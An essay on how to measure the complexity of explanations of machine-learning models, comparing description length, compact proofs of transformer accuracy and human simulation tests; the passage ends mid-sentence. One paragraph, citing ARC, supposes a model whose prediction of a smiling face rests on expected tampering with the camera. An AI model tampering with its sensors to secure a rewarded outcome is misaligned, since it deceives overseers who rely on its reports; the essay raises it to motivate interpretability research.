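# How to define the complexity of an explanation: conciseness or human simulation

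## Explanation, faithfulness and the need for a measure of complexity

An explanation of a system is an account of why it behaves as it does. The system may be a pendulum, a tax formula or a neural network, and the account may be a sentence, a diagram, a list of rules or a smaller program. People who compare explanations generally want them to match the system well, which is usually called faithfulness, and to be simple enough to use. Simplicity has no agreed definition, and philosophers of science, psychologists and researchers who study machine-learning models have all proposed ways to measure it.

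Explanation complexity is whatever makes an explanation hard to state, hold in mind or use. Most proposals measure it in one of two ways. Some count the bits or parts of the explanation itself. Others measure what a person can do with the explanation, above all whether that person can predict what the system will do next.

### What makes an explanation faithful

A scientific explanation answers a "why" question by closing a gap between what current theory leads people to expect and what they observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take this account from the philosophy of science and apply it to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithms inside neural networks. They add that explanations compress. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace the whole record of a pendulum's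 positions, because the record contains a regularity. Compression is not sufficient for explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the document inside it but does not help anyone understand the document.

Definitions in machine learning tend to be more operational. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats the system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function *g* that approximates *f* and is interpretable by humans "according to some criterion". Most of the difficulty is in defining that criterion.

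Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the behaviour or the inner working of the thing it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's steps. To check explanatory faithfulness, a researcher runs both on the same inputs and compares, layer by layer, the intermediate values the explanation predicts with those the model computes. For example, two programs may sort a list by different methods and always return the same result. A description of one is then behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the other.

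*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adopts the stricter standard that an explanation must track the computation the model actually uses. It adds a test for omissions, in which the researcher replaces every internal variable that the explanation leaves out with values from a baseline distribution and checks whether the behaviour persists. An explanation can pass this test and still include redundant variables. Removing them is risky, because a variable that seems redundant may matter on rare inputs.

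### Why faithfulness alone cannot rank explanations

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that one can always give a perfect explanation of a computer program by revealing all its operations and parameters. Their example of scale is ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters, which performs some ten billion arithmetic operations on a single picture. A printout of all this would contain no errors, but it would not help a reader understand why ResNet classified a given photograph as a dog.

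In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the full trace of a network's computation on an input the "straightforward explanation" and score it against qualities that philosophers have said make one explanation better than another. The trace does well on many of them, since it is accurate and precise, makes testable predictions, and gives an unbroken causal chain from input to output. But it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new, and they judge it a poor explanation mainly because it is not simple. Ranking explanations by faithfulness alone would put it at the top.

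So the comparison also needs a measure of complexity. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) defines explanation complexity as the amount of information in the explanatory model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures often called simplicity: parsimony, the number of entities an explanation uses; conciseness, its length in bits against a given background theory; and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the right measure for interpretability still an open question.

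Once error and complexity can both be measured, one can plot them against each other. Rao defines this curve exactly, using Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, for the complexity axis. For a system *f* and a complexity budget *k*, let ε(*k*) be the smallest error that any explanation *g* with *K*(*g*) ≤ *k* can achieve. For an error tolerance δ, let κ(δ) be the smallest budget that keeps the error within δ. Both describe the same curve, since ε(*k*) ≤ δ exactly when *k* ≥ κ(δ). The curve never rises, because a larger budget still permits every explanation that a smaller one did. If error means the worst error on any input, the curve reaches zero only at *k* = *K*(*f*), because a function that agreed with *f* on every input would be *f*, and so could not be simpler than *f*.

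*K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program for the system's behaviour, and the system as built may be far longer. An explanation can therefore be much shorter than a redundant system and still be exactly right. It has to lose accuracy only when it is shorter than *K*(*f*).

In practice, researchers use cruder counts of complexity and get rougher curves of faithfulness against complexity. LIME fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour around one input, and its complexity can be adjusted by changing the number of input features with a non-zero weight. DeepRED, which converts a network into a decision tree, is towards the faithful end of the curve, and its trees can be very large. Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging a method along the whole curve from most interpretable to most complete, because a single point gives little information. This is sensible, but researchers must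 decide what the complexity axis measures before they can draw the curve.

### A table and an automaton

Suppose a function takes ten bits and returns one. The ten bits sit in a ring of cells, so the tenth cell is next to the first. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs.

Explanation A is a table with 1,024 rows, one for each input, and the output beside it.

Explanation B relies on a cellular automaton: a set of cells that all change together, step by step, each taking its new value from its own present value and those of its neighbours by one fixed rule. In the elementary kind every cell holds 0 or 1 and the rule looks only at the cell and its immediate left and right neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight answers. There are 256 such lists, and by convention they carry the numbers 0 to 255. B is the instruction "apply rule 45 for 1,000 steps, then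 read the first cell", together with the rule:

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of cell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In words, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, except that a 0 with a 1 on its right copies its left neighbour. The input 0000010000 becomes 1111010111 after the first of 1,000 steps and 0000111100 after the second.

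If both explanations give the right output on every input, their behavioural faithfulness is perfect, and only complexity can distinguish them. (Their explanatory faithfulness would depend on what is inside the system. A memory chip full of stored outputs works like A, and a circuit that runs the automaton works like B.)

B is much shorter than A, but A is much easier for a person to simulate. A needs 1,024 bits for its outputs alone. B needs 22 bits (eight for the rule, ten for the number of steps and four for the choice of cell), provided that the reader already knows what an elementary cellular automaton is. To simulate A, a reader looks up one entry in the table. To simulate B, a reader updates ten cells 1,000 times, which is 10,000 updates and takes about two and three-quarter hours at one update a second with no mistakes.

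The figure of 10,000 assumes that the reader follows B as written, but sometimes less work is enough. Wolfram observes in *A New Kind of Science* that patterns in a ring of limited size always repeat eventually, so a reader who keeps every row can stop calculating when an earlier one reappears. For example, ten zeros turn into ten ones and then back into ten zeros, so the reader can determine the output for that input after two steps. Rule 45 is a good choice here because it makes such shortcuts rarer. Wolfram reports that it is the only elementary rule whose repetition periods seem always to stay close to the maximum, 2ⁿ steps for a ring of *n* cells.

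If rule 240 replaces rule 45, each cell copies its left neighbour, so the pattern moves one place round the ring at every step. After 1,000 steps it has gone round exactly 100 times and is back where it began, so the output is the first bit of the input. This explanation has exactly as many bits as B, but a reader who spots the rotation needs no updates, while a reader who misses it does all 10,000. The contrast between the two rules is an extreme case of what Wolfram (1984) found in *Universality and complexity in cellular automata*: classes of automata differ in how far one can predict their outcome from the starting state. An explanation's length in bits does not reflect that difference. The effort needed to work out the output does, but it depends on the reader, so a measure of effort must specify one.

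The example also raises a problem for judging explanations by effort alone. Table A is a complete copy of the system's behaviour, like the ResNet printout, and does not show that the outputs follow a pattern. Its advantage also depends on the system being small. With twenty input bits, the table has 1,048,576 rows, whereas B grows by only one bit and requires 20,000 updates. A is long and hard to hold in mind, while B is laborious to use. The definition of explanation complexity covers all of these factors but does not specify how to weigh them against each other.

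Kolmogorov complexity does not supply one either. Rao assigns it to the function that an explanation computes, and A and B compute the same function, so they receive the same score. Rao also equates the score with the "minimal cognitive resources needed to understand the function's behavior", which is hard to accept for a 22-bit recipe that takes hours to follow, because the measure ignores running time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closer to the difficulty with a further virtue, local decodability, which means that a reader should be able to retrieve and use one part of an explanation without working through the whole. The table has this property to the highest degree. They write that a compressed explanation without it takes substantial computation to query and does not help human understanding.

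### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the best-known classification of interpretability tests, which groups them by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. For instance, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors, ideally using explanations written by other people as a baseline. This method provides the most direct evidence, but it is also the most expensive because it takes up experts' time.

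Human-grounded evaluation still uses human subjects but simplifies the task so lay people can take part. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or say how the input would have to change to alter the output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher computes a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in a linear model, and uses it as a proxy, a quantity that is easier to obtain than the one that matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once human experiments have validated the type of model. They also doubt that a proxy carries over well from one type of model to another, because it is not obvious how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (stored typical examples) when one prototype can hold much more information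 than one feature.

Conciseness is a functionally-grounded measure, and tests of simulation are human-grounded. Neither tests an explanation in a real application, so success at predicting outputs is also a proxy for what the user ultimately wants. In the running example, B does better on the functional test and A does better on the human one, and either could be better in an application. Someone who needs one answer quickly is better served by the table. Someone who wants to know whether the function has any structure, and has time to study it, learns more from the rule. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect needs to vary with the user's time and expertise, and suggest that specialists may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

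The scheme favours the human-simulation view because it judges formal measures by human experiments. Herman gives a reason to resist this. People find an explanation easier to understand and trust when it matches their expectations, so if those expectations are wrong, an explanation can do well in a human test because it shares the mistake. Herman calls explanations that give up some faithfulness to suit the user "persuasive", and those that are as faithful as their format allows "descriptive". The objection is strongest against ratings of quality or trust, and weaker against prediction tasks, where readers' answers are checked against the system's actual output, though a test that samples only ordinary inputs could still miss the error. Herman also concedes something to the human-simulation view by counting a limit on an explanation's complexity as a persuasive step, because the best level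 may depend on the reader.

The dispute is partly about what complexity is and partly about facts. Those who measure conciseness treat complexity as a property of the explanation, the same for everyone. They have to defend their choice of reference language, the vocabulary or code in which they count the bits; rule 45 takes eight bits only because the rules are already numbered by convention. For those who measure simulation, complexity is a relation between an explanation and a reader, so they have to specify the reader, the task and the time allowed. The two sides also disagree about whether the work of running an explanation is part of its complexity or should be counted separately, and about whether a short explanation that nobody can use is worse than a usable one shaped to please its audience. One factual question is whether shorter explanations are generally easier for people to use.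 If they are, length would be an easy and adequate proxy despite cases like B. The other is whether a language model can simulate explanations in place of human readers, which would remove much of the expense of measuring simulation directly.

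## The case for measuring conciseness

A measure of conciseness is mainly useful for choosing between two explanations that both seem to fit the evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of two teams, Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, who analysed the same kind of network, which had learned to multiply elements of a mathematical group. Each team's explanation appeared valid, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent. With no agreed criteria for comparing them, other researchers could only suspend judgement or go by personal preference. An exact measure of simplicity would be one such criterion.

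### Entities, bits and programs

Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation *E*:

Pars(*E*) = number of entities in *E*

The result depends on what counts as an entity. The automaton B consists of a rule, a number of steps and a choice of cell, which makes three entities, or ten if each of the rule's eight cases counts separately. Table A has 1,024 rows, but it scores better than the automaton if the whole table counts as one entity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same complaint, and add that parsimony treats a very complicated entity and a very simple one alike. In their rubric for judging interpretability methods, a method that uses only parsimony gets partial credit for simplicity.

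Conciseness is description length:

DL(*E*) = |*E*|ₜ

This is the length of *E* in bits for someone who already has the background theory *t*. The measure comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, in which an efficient code gives short strings to likely messages and long strings to unlikely ones. A message with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. If the code reflects how plausible each explanation is before seeing the data, the automaton's 22 bits correspond to a prior probability of 1 in 2²², or about one in four million.

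This connection with probability gives a reason to think that conciseness is relevant to truth as well as to convenience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. In their version, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

log P(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k* is a measure of complexity. If *k* is description length and the logarithm is to base 2, the difference equals the logarithm of P(data | *E*) × P(*E*). By Bayes' theorem, the explanation with the highest score is then also the most probable one given the data.

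The formula penalizes special pleading. Suppose the automaton fitted one observed output badly. One could add an exception for that input, but picking out one input from 1,024 takes ten bits, so the exception improves the score only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use conspiracy theories, an example they take from Wojtowicz and DeDeo, to show what happens without such a penalty. These theories often account for odd facts better than the official story does, but they need a great deal of ad hoc reasoning to explain away the contrary evidence.

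Kolmogorov complexity, *k*(*E*), is the length of the shortest program that produces *E*, so it doesn't depend on how someone happened to write the explanation down. It is nearly the same for table A and the automaton, because a short program can print the whole table by running rule 45 on every input. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers can only find a short program and report its length as an upper limit.

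### The entropy of a feature attribution

Many explanations of machine-learning models are lists of importance scores, one for each input feature. An explanation of a loan decision might give scores to income, age, debts and postcode. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure the complexity of such a list by how evenly it spreads the importance. If feature *i* has score *a*ᵢ, its share of the total is

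*p*ᵢ = |*a*ᵢ| / (|*a*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ|)

and the complexity of the explanation is the entropy of the shares:

*C* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ ln *p*ₙ)

With four equal shares of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, which is the maximum for four features. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.94, the same as about 2.6 equally important features would give, since e^0.94 ≈ 2.6. If one feature has all the importance, the entropy is 0. The first two cases have different entropies but the same parsimony, because both have four features with non-zero scores.

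Although the formula does not include a reader, Bhatt and colleagues want low complexity because people cannot process much information at once. An explanation that uses every feature may be too difficult for a user even if it is faithful. They treat faithfulness as a separate requirement and measure it by setting groups of features to baseline values and checking how well the resulting changes in the model's output correlate with the groups' total scores.

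Because the entropy is a formula, a program can try to reduce it. Suppose one method gives two features the scores (−1, 0) and another gives them (0, 1). Each explanation has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum of ln 2. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose a search that starts from each explanation and moves towards the average one feature at a time, as long as the entropy falls. It also searches from the average towards each explanation, and keeps the simplest result it finds. This result is never more complex than any of the original explanations, so in this example its entropy must be 0. Only a single-feature explanation has an entropy of 0, so the search must discard what one of the two methods found.

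### Turning an explanation into a proof

Entropy and description length need a separate test of faithfulness, whereas compact proofs measure simplicity and faithfulness together. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns an explanation of a network into a proof that the network gives the right answer at least a certain fraction of the time.

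The method begins with a trained network and an explanation of how it works. The researcher uses the explanation to write a program *C*, which takes the network's weights (its learned parameters) and returns a number. The explanation suggests which calculations *C* can skip. For anything it leaves out, *C* must use the value that would most reduce the network's accuracy. The researcher then proves mathematically that, for any weights, the number *C* returns is no greater than the true accuracy. Finally, the researcher runs *C* on the actual weights. The mathematical argument and the record of this run together prove a lower bound, *b*, on this network's accuracy.

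The mathematical argument is short compared with the run, so the proof's length is measured by the amount of computation in the run. Gross and colleagues count this in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The argument holds for any weights, so a mistaken explanation can make the bound low but not false. At one extreme, a proof with no computation establishes that the accuracy is at least zero. At the other, running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network.

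To test the method, Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network that language models use. Each received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check every one. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

The explanation is that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Attention is the weight the network gives each item in its input, and here it grew by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increased by one. The order of the sequence hardly mattered. When the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

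They then wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this explanation. The sequences they call pure each contain at most three distinct numbers. They proved that the network is right on a given sequence if it is right on every pure sequence that has the same largest and last numbers and uses only numbers from the given sequence. This gives the "cubic" proof, which requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position. The shorter "sub-cubic" proofs also use the fact that the network attends more to larger numbers, so they can treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

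| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Shortest form for attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The direct path in the last row is the route from input to output that bypasses attention. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and loses fewer than five percentage points of accuracy. The sub-cubic proof is sixteen times shorter than the cubic proof, but loses another 25 points.

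The averaging step shows how two proofs of about the same length can differ in quality. A short proof often has to bound the sum of two terms by finding the lowest value of each separately. Suppose the terms are 10*y* and −10*y*, where *y* is 0 or 1. Their sum is always 0. But their lowest values, 0 and −10, occur at different values of *y*, so adding them only proves that the sum is at least −10. If the researcher first moves the average of the second term for each *y* into the first, the two cancel and the bound is exactly 0. This works when the researcher already knows from the explanation which quantities vary and which hardly do. In the experiment, the averaging step doubled the proven accuracy.

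The last column of the table gives another measure of complexity that doesn't require a reader. It counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the structure the proof relies on is correct. The proof that checks every input leaves 2³⁰ of them, one score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 64⁴ inputs. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, a correlation that Gross and colleagues call suggestive.

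They also found that faithfulness affects the bound among proofs of the same length. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the table of attention scores with a simpler one that depends only on the size of the attended number. The closer a network's real scores were to the simpler table, the higher the accuracy the proof could establish. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound. All this evidence comes from one toy task, although the researchers checked the technique on another 604 networks with sequences of different lengths.

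Proof length differs from the length of an explanation in bits because it also counts the work of running a calculation. Suppose a circuit applies rule 45 to ten cells for 1,000 steps, and someone wants to prove that its output is 1 on at least half of the 1,024 inputs. Running the circuit on every input takes about ten million cell updates. A shorter proof works out what one step does to each of the 1,024 patterns, which takes 10,240 updates, and then combines the results into longer runs, reaching 1,000 steps after 14 combinations. The total is about 25,000 operations. With rule 240 the proof is a few lines long, because the output is the first bit of the input, which is 1 in exactly half of the inputs. Proof length therefore shows, without testing people, which rule is easier to reason about.

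### Extending the method beyond toy tasks

The main technical obstacle is noise, the small effects that every explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume that these effects combine in the worst possible way. In the networks that find the largest number, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. Gross and colleagues could safely simplify the product, but when they simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the bound became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, human-interpretable reason why small errors don't build up. One remedy they suggest is replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

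Their networks also lacked a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of neurons that transforms its input non-linearly and that most transformers have. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to the MLP of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what this layer computes by trying every input. Yip and colleagues object that the resulting description is as large as what it describes and so compresses nothing.

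They found that the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles together approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

where the integral runs from −π to π, *c* is a candidate answer, *k* is one of a few frequencies that the network uses, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. After they set aside a linear part, which is easy to handle, the remaining curve never has a slope steeper than 2. The error from each rectangle therefore cannot exceed a limit that depends on the rectangle's width and position. Adding up these limits takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the total holds for every input.

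Yip and colleagues proved upper bounds on the relative error of between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency. These bounds are informative because they are below 1, but the actual errors were only 0.03 to 0.05. The researchers attribute the gap to their own incomplete understanding. Rectangles that overlap in one place partly make up for gaps in another, and the researchers do not know how to calculate this effect efficiently. They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron used the same main frequency for input and output, as the explanation requires.

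The most recent attempt, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each network. It starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the internal activity of many layers in terms of one shared list of features. The proof then bounds the error layer by layer. If the features reproduce one layer with an error of at most ε, and the next layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor *K*, then the error at the next layer is at most *K*ε plus any new error the features introduce there. These factors multiply, so a factor of 2 at each of ten layers would multiply an initial error by 1,024. The bounds are informative for a single MLP layer of a language model with 33 million parameters, but vacuous for the whole model.

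The same work reports some progress on the case of the two conflicting explanations. Wu and colleagues studied networks that learn group operations and showed that a more detailed explanation of such a network gives a tighter bound for the same length of proof. The measure is meant to allow this kind of comparison, but for now it works only on very small networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a more limited guarantee for pretrained transformers, that an attention pattern seen on one input will persist under any sufficiently small change to that input. This does not bound the model's accuracy over all inputs.

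### Reasons to leave the reader out

The simplest argument for measuring conciseness is that it takes less work than testing people. With 151 networks and 102 strategies, Gross and colleagues had 15,402 pairs of networks and proofs to compare, far more than anyone could put in front of human subjects. The results are also repeatable, because the same program gives the same bound on the same weights. Scoring an attribution by its entropy takes even less work, just one line of arithmetic. Compact proofs take more work than these numbers suggest, however, because someone with expert knowledge first has to write the proof strategies.

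If a computer can calculate a measure, it can also optimise it, whereas nobody could run tens of thousands of training steps with a human judgement at each one. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that in an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at each neuron accounts for about 30% of the signal there on average. Adding a penalty for the rest of the signal during training raised this share to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reproducing the model's activity. The researchers then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. But a much stronger penalty halved the fidelity of the full reconstruction in that layer, so it is unsafe to optimise simplicity without also measuring faithfulness.

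Herman worries that human tests favour explanations that match what people already expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which plausible-looking explanations of neural networks later turned out to be incomplete or entirely made up. Measuring conciseness avoids rewarding familiarity, but an explanation's length alone doesn't show whether it is true. "The network returns the largest number" is equally short whether or not the network does so. Compact proofs handle this better than a bit count, because the bound falls when the explanation is wrong.

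The last argument, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), concerns explanations that no human will read. ARC funded the work of Gross and colleagues. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a model that predicts that a camera will show a smiling human face. The model may predict this because it represents a person standing in front of the camera, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. ARC wants an explanation specific enough to distinguish these two reasons. If a program can check whether a new prediction has the same explanation as earlier ones, nobody needs to understand the explanation.

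ARC regards finding a human-comprehensible explanation as a "significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all. With a formal definition of explanation and a program that verifies explanations, finding one would become a search with an objective that is easy to compute. ARC considers the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. An explanation of some simple behaviour of GPT-3 might itself need up to 175 billion parameters. No person could understand an explanation that large, but a computer might find it while training the model.

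This is a good argument against requiring a human reader, but it does not show that shorter explanations are better. ARC doubts that explanations are always smaller than the systems they explain. Its counterexample is the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton whose rules take perhaps 200 bits to state. Some regularity in its behaviour might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells, and an explanation that specified the pattern would be longer than the rules. ARC responds by comparing computation instead of length. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can explain a strong regularity only if they often arise from random starting cells. A search that uses as much computation as the model uses to simulate random cells should then find them too. ARC presents this as a plausible conjecture for which it has no clear counterexample.

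### Understanding as compression

The arguments so far are mostly practical. Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as compression* (2019) provides philosophical support by closely connecting understanding with compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the idea, a person understands a series of observations if they have an explanation that puts the data into a shorter form, from which they could reproduce the data or predict future data. Purely random data contain no regularity, so nobody can compress them and there is nothing to understand. On this view, finding the shorter form is a large part of understanding, so conciseness is more than a convenient proxy for it.

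The main objection to measuring conciseness is that a zip file compresses a document without making it any clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that explanations are a particular kind of compression, the kind that helps people understand. This answers the zip file example, but it makes the measure depend on the reader, since one now has to ask which compressions help whom. They accept this elsewhere in the same work, where they say that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what that person wants to do with it.

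A second reply is to require that a compression predict new cases as well as store old ones, which a computer can test without reference to a human reader. A zip file of a pendulum's recorded positions only reproduces the record, while the equation of motion also gives the next position. This requirement excludes the zip file but not the automaton, whose 22 bits give the right output even for inputs nobody has tried. However, a person would have to spend hours calculating that output. Whether such a person "could" predict the data in the sense that understanding requires is a question about people, and it cannot be answered by counting bits.

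## The case for measuring human simulation

Some researchers judge how complex an explanation is by testing what people can do with it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) writes that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton calls this simulatability.

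The work of using a model can be far out of proportion to its size. Lipton's example is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. A full tree with 20 levels of yes/no questions has more than a million possible endings, but a reader answers only 20 questions to reach one of them. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two versions, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. Table A does well only on the computation measure, and automaton B does well only on the size measure.

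Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that because human abilities are limited, the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. That still leaves room to disagree about B, which takes about 170 times as long as a one-minute calculation. The definition more clearly gives Lipton grounds to reject the common assumption that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a linear model with very many features or a very deep tree can be harder to work through than a compact neural network.

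### Calculating, predicting and feeling sure

Carrying out a calculation does not require insight. Someone could apply rule 45 correctly for nearly three hours and be no better at guessing the output for the next input. Predicting a system's outputs after studying an explanation is a different ability. For example, a reader who spots the rotation in rule 240 can predict its outputs without calculating anything. Most experiments test prediction, and experimenters now use "simulatability" to mean how well a person can predict a system's outputs with the help of an explanation.

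People can also feel that they understand a system even when they cannot predict it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer yes/no questions. In both rounds the participants saw GPT-4's answer to a related question, and in the second they also saw its explanation of that answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant drew the wrong conclusion about how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers. If Hong and Roth had measured only confidence, the explanations would have looked very successful.

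### How a simulation test works

In the simplest test, a person sees an input and an explanation and says what the output will be. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed this, but many explanations give away the answer. LIME, for example, reports the model's predicted probability along with the weights of the features, so the person only has to read it off. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoid the problem by using different inputs for study and for testing. Their procedure has four steps:

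1. The participant studies a set of inputs with the system's outputs, but without explanations.
2. The participant predicts the system's outputs for new inputs.
3. The participant studies the first set again, this time with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the inputs in step 2 again.

The score is the gain in accuracy between the two rounds of prediction. Someone who gets 20 of 32 right in the first round and 24 in the second gains 12.5 percentage points. Without the first round, a researcher could not tell how many the participant would have guessed correctly anyway.

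These steps test forward simulation, in which the participant predicts the system's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input and the system's output for it, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. In the second round, the participant also sees an explanation of the original output. The explanation does not contain the answer, because it is about the original input.

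Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the system was wrong on half of them. Otherwise, a participant who knew the subject could score well by giving the correct answer to every question, since a good system is usually correct. They required a prediction for every input so that an explanation that applied to only a few cases would not look better than it was.

### What Hase and Bansal found

They tested neural networks on two tasks. In one, the network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, it used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

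Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights for five features. Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction would very probably stay the same. The prototype method showed the most similar stored example, and the decision-boundary method showed a series of small edits that would reverse the prediction. The composite method combined the other four.

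The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 usable tests, with 2,166 responses in total. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. It groups the same responses in two ways, by task and by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
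|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

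Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant at the 5% level: LIME on the income records and the prototype method in the counterfactual test. About one result in twenty would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect, so these two are only moderate evidence. The intervals are also too wide to show that the other methods don't work. LIME's gain on the income records could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points.

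One of the film reviews shows how a very short explanation can fail its reader. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's entire explanation was the word "bittersweet", which is about as simple as an explanation can be by a count of bits or parts. Participants then had to predict the network's output for an altered sentence, which replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule didn't apply to the new sentence, because it only covers sentences that contain "bittersweet". Across all the methods, 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after the explanations, and no method improved on the first round.

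Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted success. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. That range does not rule out a relationship, but relying on ratings is risky. The composite method was among the two highest rated on both tasks and did not clearly improve accuracy on either.

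### Precision and generality

A language model can explain its own answers in ordinary prose. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapted counterfactual simulation to such explanations. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives as its reason that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If the model answers that penguins cannot fly, its answer is correct, but its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

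To score an explanation, the researchers collect related questions and keep the set *C*\* of questions whose answers a reader can infer from the explanation. Precision measures how often those inferences are correct:

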